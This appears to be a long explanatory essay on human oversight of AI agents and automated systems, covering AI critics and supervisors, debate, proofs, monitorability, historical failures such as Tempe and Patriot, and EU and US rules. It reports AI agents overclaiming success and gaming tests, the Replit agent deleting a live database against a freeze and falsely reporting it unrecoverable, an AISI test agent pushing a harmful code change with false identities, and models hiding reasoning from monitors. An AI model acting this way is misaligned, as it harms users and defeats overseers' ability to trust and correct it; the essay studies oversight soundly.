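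Later findings also suggest that AI agents overclaim, but don't show that training on approval is the cause. The disputed claims in coding agents' work reports mostly overstated success, as described earlier. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents trying to invent a training technique achieved at most 15% of the gains from one that human researchers had devised. They subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

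### Critics that point to a flaw

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's work and points out what seems wrong. The reviewer can then check whether a specific problem is real, which is often much easier than searching for problems unaided. A clerk may not think to ask whether a product recall also covers gift sets that contain the product, but can look it up once a critic raises the question.

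Suppose a clerk working alone finds 40% of the errors in a batch of refunds, while a critic flags 80%. If the clerk confirms 90% of the errors the critic flags and still finds 40% of the ones it missed, together they catch 80%. If the clerk checks only the critic's list, they catch 72%. The critic helps a great deal in either case, provided the clerk can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

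Wen and colleagues (2024) warned that researchers had rarely tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models on mistakes that agents had made on their own. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they refunded customers, handled recalls and corrected stock records. They could go wrong by following an outdated policy, confusing two customers with the same name or skipping a memo with a dull title.

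Thirteen AI models each read the records of 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The models were told that every run had failed, but not why, and had to pick one step and propose a different action. The researchers then restored the simulation to that point, substituted the proposed action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They also restarted the agent from the same point with its original action, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the correction.

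This method tests a criticism by checking whether acting on it works, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of where the run went wrong. The models' corrections raised the success rate by 32 to 51 points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the runs could not be repaired by any model.

A reviewer who accepts a model's correction can make an agent's work worse, as one failed run shows. The agent had handled a late delivery, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models proposed a new email, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of its five attempts. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund, and the agent then failed all five times. Without that change, it had succeeded in three of five attempts from the same point.

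### Judging an action before it happens

Knowing that a run has failed is a big advantage that people approving a payment don't have. Canale and Soulis therefore ran a second test in which AI supervisors watched runs unfold without knowing how they would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with another.

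| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in good runs | Gain in success, failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run and left most successful runs alone, but fewer than half of their interventions in failing runs made the run succeed. Runs averaged 17 irreversible actions, so intervening somewhere in a run was much easier than stopping the right action and choosing the right replacement.

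GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining failures afterwards, gaining 45.2 points on the same 62 runs, but it was the weakest live supervisor. Its live interventions tended to come early, and most made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear gap between the two, so this may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. It is still a reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

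The test also makes supervision look easier than it would be in a real office, because seven in ten runs were heading for failure. If only one run in 100 were, and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept its rates of intervening in failing and successful runs, only about one in nine of its interventions would be in a failing run. Needless interventions did almost no harm in the simulation because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but people in an office might learn to ignore them, as they do other false alarms.

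The agents were also small models making unintentional mistakes, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison. Its results are most encouraging for an arrangement it did not test, in which a supervisor that detects problems but often chooses the wrong fix would hold the refund and ask a person, who may know the right one.

### Two sides and a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Suppose a clerk is judging whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine. The model arguing that it is a fraud might point out that the notice of the change came from an email address one letter different from the supplier's usual one. The clerk would probably not have spotted this alone but can easily confirm it.

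The argument for debate between two AI models is that a false claim is hard to defend against an equally able opponent who wants to expose it. The judge only has to follow the dispute to a point they can check, without mastering the whole subject. Debate fails if the disagreement never reaches such a point, or if the more persuasive side wins regardless of the facts. It also fails if both models hold the same false belief, because neither will challenge it.

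In early experiments, debate helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people about passages that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit for AI judges on such questions, but mixed results where the judge could see everything the debaters could. The evidence for debate is therefore weaker where an expert's advantage over a clerk lies in reasoning rather than access to a document, as it often does.

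In a 2026 experiment by Overman and Bayati, cited by Canale and Soulis, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, misaligned agent on a set of coding tasks.

Debate could also help when an agent presents only one option, as in the farming trial, because a second agent would defend the alternative. But choosing yield per hectare or yield per dollar is not a factual error that an opponent could expose, so the analyst would learn from the debate that there was a choice to make and would still have to make it.

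### Proofs that nobody has to read

In mathematics, a computer can do almost all of the checking. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

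Reading the long version at one line per second, without stopping, would take more than six months, and reading the short one would take about 21 hours. Nobody had to read either to know that the proof was valid, but the shorter version is useful to people who want to understand why the hypothesis is true.

People still have to check the statement being proved. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line, apart from some "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the formal version wrongly counted other zeros as trivial, a flawless proof would establish something weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The computer would still accept it, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician must confirm that the statement and its definitions mean what they should, and that the proof assumes nothing extra.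 This takes expertise, but many people who could never have found the proof can read the statement, which fits on a page.

A company can divide its work in a similar way by writing a specification, a precise list of what a correct result must satisfy, for a computer to enforce. For the invoices, three of the rules might be:

- Pay only into accounts that were on file before the agent started work.
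- Never pay the same invoice number twice.
- Never pay one supplier more than $10,000 in a day without a second signature.

A short program can test any list of payments against these rules before any money is sent, however many steps the agent took to produce the list. The agent that split a $24,000 bill into three payments of $8,000 would break the last rule, but not a rule that limited only single payments. However, if a thief got a false account into the file last week, paying it would break none of these rules. Paying for damaged goods would also break none of them, because the damage isn't in any record.

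The judgment the clerk applied to each payment now goes into the rules, which someone can write once, without time pressure, and correct when they fail. But any gap in the rules then applies to every payment. Agents may also find the gaps, as the programming models did when they learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. A proof is stronger than tests because it covers every case the specification describes, not only those somebody tried. Neither helps with what the specification leaves out, and nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a strategy or a treatment plan.

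### Who checks the checker?

Somebody also has to judge the work of an AI critic or supervisor, and adding a third model to watch the second leaves the same problem. People can get around this by planting known errors and measuring how many the checker finds, even when it is much better at finding errors than they are.

A company has to plant many errors to test a checker well. A checker that misses a share m of errors will find all n planted errors with probability (1 − m)^n, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/m. To be reasonably confident that a checker misses fewer than 1% of errors, the company would have to plant about 300 and see the checker find every one.

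The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify bad behaviour. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through RLHF.

AI judges can be fooled in ways that people are not. Canale and Soulis cite research in which a single token, a fragment of text as short as a punctuation mark, fooled an AI judge. For this reason, they base their own scores on what happens in the simulation instead of using AI judges.

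AI models also tend to favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested newer models on its staff's tasks in November 2026, the models preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standards. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang's team, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

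A company that has an agent review its own work should therefore expect some leniency. A model from another developer is a safer reviewer, although models trained on much the same text may share mistaken beliefs.

But a supervisor can catch mistakes made by an agent running on the same model. In the live supervision test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs. As a supervisor, it intervened in all 62 and was one of the two most effective. Apparently, a model can overlook something while issuing refunds that it notices when its only job is to look for mistakes. Preferring its own essays is a different failing from missing its own errors, so a company would have to test for each.

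A human final check doesn't guarantee an independent view. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people stopped only six that the automated check would have let through, so adding human review to that check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. People may add more when they have information the automated check lacks.

Many checkers, human and AI, also depend on the reasoning that models write out before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, described this text as a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. The text has since become less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties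 that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what that reasoning shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

In a personal comment on an earlier report from the institute, Taylor called current oversight "pretty decent" because monitors can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad. Taylor expects monitoring to get harder as models get better at evading checks and take on work that people struggle to understand.

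Checks that use outside evidence are less affected by this trend. If an agent's explanation for a changed account number becomes less trustworthy, the clerk can still phone the supplier. Someone reviewing a five-year strategy has no equivalent check, and would lose one of the few things they could use to judge it.

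## What has happened when a person had to stop a fast or dangerous machine?

In most of the experiments described so far, a missed error did no harm. In some real cases, a person was one of the last safeguards against a machine's mistake. We can compare these cases by what the person could see, how long they had, whether they could stop the machine and what their organisation rewarded.

### A test car in Tempe

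On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving.

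The street was lit and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car gave the operator almost no help. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held off braking for a second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The company relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. An alert sounded 0.2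 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for a person to prevent the collision, so the operator had to spot the danger before the software did. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet away at that point and needed about 68 feet to stop, which left her roughly a tenth of a second to brake.

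The operator's controls all worked, but Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that the system would avoid a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

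Uber had given this operator an award for her professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. That autumn it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year, the few checks they made found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

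The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Moray and Inagaki's defence of people who look away doesn't fit her well, since watching the road was her main task and watching a television show was not a competing duty. But if people predictably stop watching during long, uneventful supervision, a phone ban that the employer rarely enforces is a weak safeguard.

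### Friendly aircraft on a Patriot screen

The operator in Tempe could have seen the danger by looking up, but crews of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles, could not see their targets directly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

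Crews saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A crew that doubted an icon had little to check it against. The Defense Science Board found that the coded signals meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones "performed very poorly", as they had in many exercises. A battery could also be "very much alone" because its links to other radars were weak.

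Patriot crews also had little time. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and crews had only the time left after detection. The Patriot had a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017), an American think tank's analysis by a psychologist who had worked on the system. The Defense Science Board described crews' use of it in Iraq as "largely automatic". Crews could intervene, but the Army had trained them to trust the software.

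That training suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. But in Iraq, only nine missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, none of which did any damage. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft among eleven targets. Yet two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem in detecting computer break-ins, but here a false alarm could kill a crew.

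Trusting the software may still have been reasonable. The MIT slides suggest that failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, and firing at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If the deaths were 1,000 and 10, firing would save lives on average whenever the chance that the target was a missile exceeded about 1%, and nine of the eleven targets were missiles. But this calculation treats firing and holding fire as the only choices, when better identification would have saved the aircrews without letting missiles through. It also assumes that every missed missile would kill many people.

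After the losses, an Army briefing urged crews to operate the system manually instead of leaving it on automatic, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, along with better identification signals and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Manual control alone would have done little, because crews would still have had to decide using the same icons and unreliable signals.

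### Twenty seconds per target

A Patriot crew had to decide quickly because a missile was supposedly on its way. In the reported use of Lavender, an Israeli military system, the time pressure came from inside the organisation. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants to be killed. A source quoted in his report, part of which Longreads (2024) reproduced, said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

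According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the system was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman on the list but not a male civil defence worker, and the data behind the system reportedly included civil defence workers.

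The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

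The two accounts are partly compatible, because a directive can require an independent examination while the officers who carry it out spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the military's systems. Records of how long each review took and how many targets the reviewers rejected would do much to settle the question.

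If the sources are right, the reviewers had more power to prevent harm than the Patriot crews did, since no strike went ahead without their approval. They could also have taken longer. Spending half an hour instead of 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would raise the total from about 206 hours to 18,500, or about a year of full-time work for nine people. But an officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more targets, so a reviewer who rejected names or spent half an hour on each would have been working against that demand.

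### An instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had been using the agent to build an application. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent's instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On paper, this put a human in the loop. But the freeze and the instruction existed only as text, and the agent could run a destructive command without following either. Lemkin saw no proposal that he could refuse, and he had no way to block the command. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he later wrote that the tool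 offered no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke another one seconds after he said so.

The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. This was false, and he recovered the data, but he might have given up if he had relied on the agent's report. The agent's messages also described panic and a catastrophic error of judgement. Many headlines repeated this description, but an agent's later account of its own conduct is weak evidence of what caused it.

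No manager was pushing Lemkin to hurry, but the product encouraged him to work fast. The Register reports that a few days earlier he had praised how easily his work went live and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Replit kept previews, tests and the live application on one database, so an experiment could damage live data. According to SaaStr, users also had no planning-only mode for discussing ideas without risking changes to live code. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate the databases automatically.

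Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. The harm was smaller than some reports implied. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the data was real but the application was a demonstration, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

### Two people who said no

The best-known case of successful human judgment took place in a Soviet bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Computers processing signals from early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of missile engines.

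Petrov doubted the alarm for reasons that did not come from the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing to support the alarm. He said later that he had not been certain.

He could only advise the people who had the power to launch or stop a missile. Nobody knows what they would have done with a different report, so the popular claim that he saved the world goes beyond the evidence. His organisation did not reward him. Procedure favoured passing the alarm on, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the crisis.

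In July 2026 a person stopped an AI agent from making a harmful change to a public software project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent proposed the harmful change and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer of the project recognised the problem and refused to approve it.

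Although the agent tried persuasion, the maintainer could still read the proposed code and had no deadline, because a change to such a project normally has no effect until a maintainer accepts it.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's own staff didn't discover it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They then contained it within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the runs with tools built to catch such actions in real time. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

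### What the successful reviewers had

| Case | Evidence available | Time | Power to stop it | What the organisation encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The road ahead | 2 to 4 seconds | Full | More cars, one operator in each |
| Patriot | Icons and unreliable signals | Minutes at most | Could intervene | Trust in the software |
| Lavender, as sources describe it | Mainly the target's sex | About 20 seconds | Full | More targets |
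| Replit | Nothing beforehand | None | None | Speed |
| Petrov | Alarm, radar, own knowledge | Minutes | Advice only | Passing alarms on |
| Software maintainer | The code itself | No countdown | Full | Not known |

Formal power doesn't explain the difference. The operator in Tempe had a working brake and full authority to use it, while Petrov could only make a report. Time doesn't fully explain it either, since Petrov and the Patriot crews both had minutes.

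Both people who succeeded used evidence that did not depend on the machine's conclusion. The Patriot crews had little besides that conclusion, and the sources say the same of the officers who reviewed Lavender's targets. The operator in Tempe had excellent evidence in front of her but wasn't looking at it.

It also matters what happens if the person does nothing. The test car kept going and the Replit agent carried out its command, but the harmful code stayed out of the project. A safe default gives reviewers time but does not make them use it. If the accounts of Lavender are accurate, each strike waited for a person's approval, but the organisation's demand for targets cut the review to 20 seconds.

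### The saves that nobody recorded

These explanations come from six cases, all chosen because something dramatic happened. They can show that a working brake doesn't guarantee a stop, or that a person can resist pressure from an agent, but not how often human review works, because nobody investigates when a test-car operator brakes in time and drives on.

Investigations of disasters don't show how often people prevent them. Suppose the records contain ten disasters that a person failed to stop. The catch rate would be 99% if people had stopped another 990 without leaving a record, but only 50% if they had stopped ten.

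The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. The takeover may have prevented a worse collision, but it is on the list because of the parked car. It would not have counted as a crash if the operator had steered into an empty space.

Famous successes, by contrast, make human intervention look more reliable than the evidence supports. Petrov is famous because he was right, and one correct decision is weak evidence of what other officers would have done. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. AISI similarly cautions that its incident involved few events under unusual conditions, and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

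Knowing the outcome also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. An attack with only five missiles seems implausible now that everyone knows there were none. If a small strike had been real, the same reasoning would look like a fatal excuse for ignoring a warning.

Counting successful interventions requires records from days without crashes. Uber collected some of these records by prompting the operator, on a tablet in the car after each takeover, to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Those marks could have given a rough count of successful interventions, but they would have missed every hazard that an operator failed to notice and that passed without a crash, such as a pedestrian who reached the kerb just in time.

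## What do laws and military rules ask of the human decider?

European Union and US Department of Defense rules both call for human oversight, but in different forms. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, and EU data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement. The Defense Department's directive calls for people to exercise judgment over the use of force, though they do not always have to approve each strike.

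### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or identify faces in a crowd. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the Act would not require anyone to oversee the invoice agent.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to do five things. The Act doesn't say how to test them, but these are some possibilities:

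| The overseer must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Plant faults and count how many the overseer notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong outputs and count how many the overseer accepts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask the overseer to explain a sample of outputs |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override some outputs and see whether anything changes |
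| Stop the system in a safe state | Press the stop button at different moments |

An inspector could check a stop button quickly, but the tests with planted errors require running experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

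The Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, warning people about the bias did not reduce their omission errors. A company could therefore teach its staff about automation bias, as the Act seems to require, and still leave much of the problem unsolved.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have other duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, and keep its logs for at least six months. This division makes sense because a provider can build a good override button but can't control how many cases an employer gives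 each reviewer. Neither article mentions time to review, though a regulator could read it into "support".

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two-person crews who shared a display made as many errors as people working alone. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those settings can deprive someone of their freedom.

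### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 neither article binds anyone yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

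Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than other software because developers update them often, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

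### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

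The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which is to have an employee click "confirm". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this loophole harder to use in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

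The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

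So an organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by putting a person after the machine. This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority, since the bank had the right to decide but the score largely determined the result. The judgment's scope is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the scores. The Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement with the score can't settle the matter alone, just as it couldn't for permission prompts.

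Lawmakers may still change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected to a Commission proposal under which the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise text from discussions in the EU's Council appeared to have dropped that change.

### Judgment without approving every strike

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, as well as realistic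 testing.

A commander can exercise this judgment well before a weapon fires. Suppose a ship's captain switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically. The captain has judged that an attack is likely, that no friendly aircraft are near and that the gun is reliable enough. Nobody approves the individual shots, because a missile could hit the ship before a person decided. A rule that a person must approve every strike would forbid using the gun this way.

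The flexibility is reasonable when decisions must be made in seconds, and approval of each strike protects few people if the reviewer spends 20 seconds on it, as officers reportedly did with Lavender. But the word "appropriate" also makes the rule hard to break, because the directive sets no minimum time or standard of evidence. A commander who switched on the gun near a busy air route could claim to have exercised judgment too, and someone would then have to show that the judgment was bad.

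In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces operate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons without human involvement. When Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

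The dispute matters even if neither side wanted such weapons yet, because the directive permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive more easily than a contract with someone else. Still, the Pentagon's objection has some force, because a limit in a contract lets a company decide a question of defence policy without voters having a say.

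In June 2026, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but committee approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI could choose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

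### Do the rules ask for something people can't do?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks most such rules rest on an unchecked assumption. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, and sorted them by what they require.

| What the policies ask for | Number | Example | Green's objection |
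|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Token human involvement is enough to avoid them |
| Human discretion | 14 | Court rulings on risk scores in sentencing | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No policy defines "meaningful" |

The SCHUFA judgment weakened the objection to the GDPR. The objection about discretion draws on American courts, where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so their discretion introduced bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers followed biased advice as readily as fair advice.

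Some official guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This can push reviewers into making mistakes. Suppose an algorithm is right about 950 of 1,000 benefit claims, and an agency expects its staff to override 100 to show their independence. If they find all 50 errors, their other 50 overrides will turn right answers into wrong ones and accuracy will stay at 95%, and if they miss any errors, accuracy will fall.

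Green also complains that these policies make bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so, a question the court avoided by pointing to the judge's discretion.

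Green would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, first from laboratory experiments and later from monitoring. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

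The evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms in some settings. The breast screening trial went well, and Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But results vary widely between settings, which is a good reason to make each agency test its own arrangement. The AI Act puts duties on organisations and requires that oversight can be effective, but neither oversight article makes a deployer show that its reviewers catch errors. Under Green's plan, uncritical approval could move to a higher level, because a busy council could approve a department's report without reading it closely.

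### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when a complex system fails and the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, takes the blame. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's version the person takes the damage and the reputations of the company and its machine are protected.

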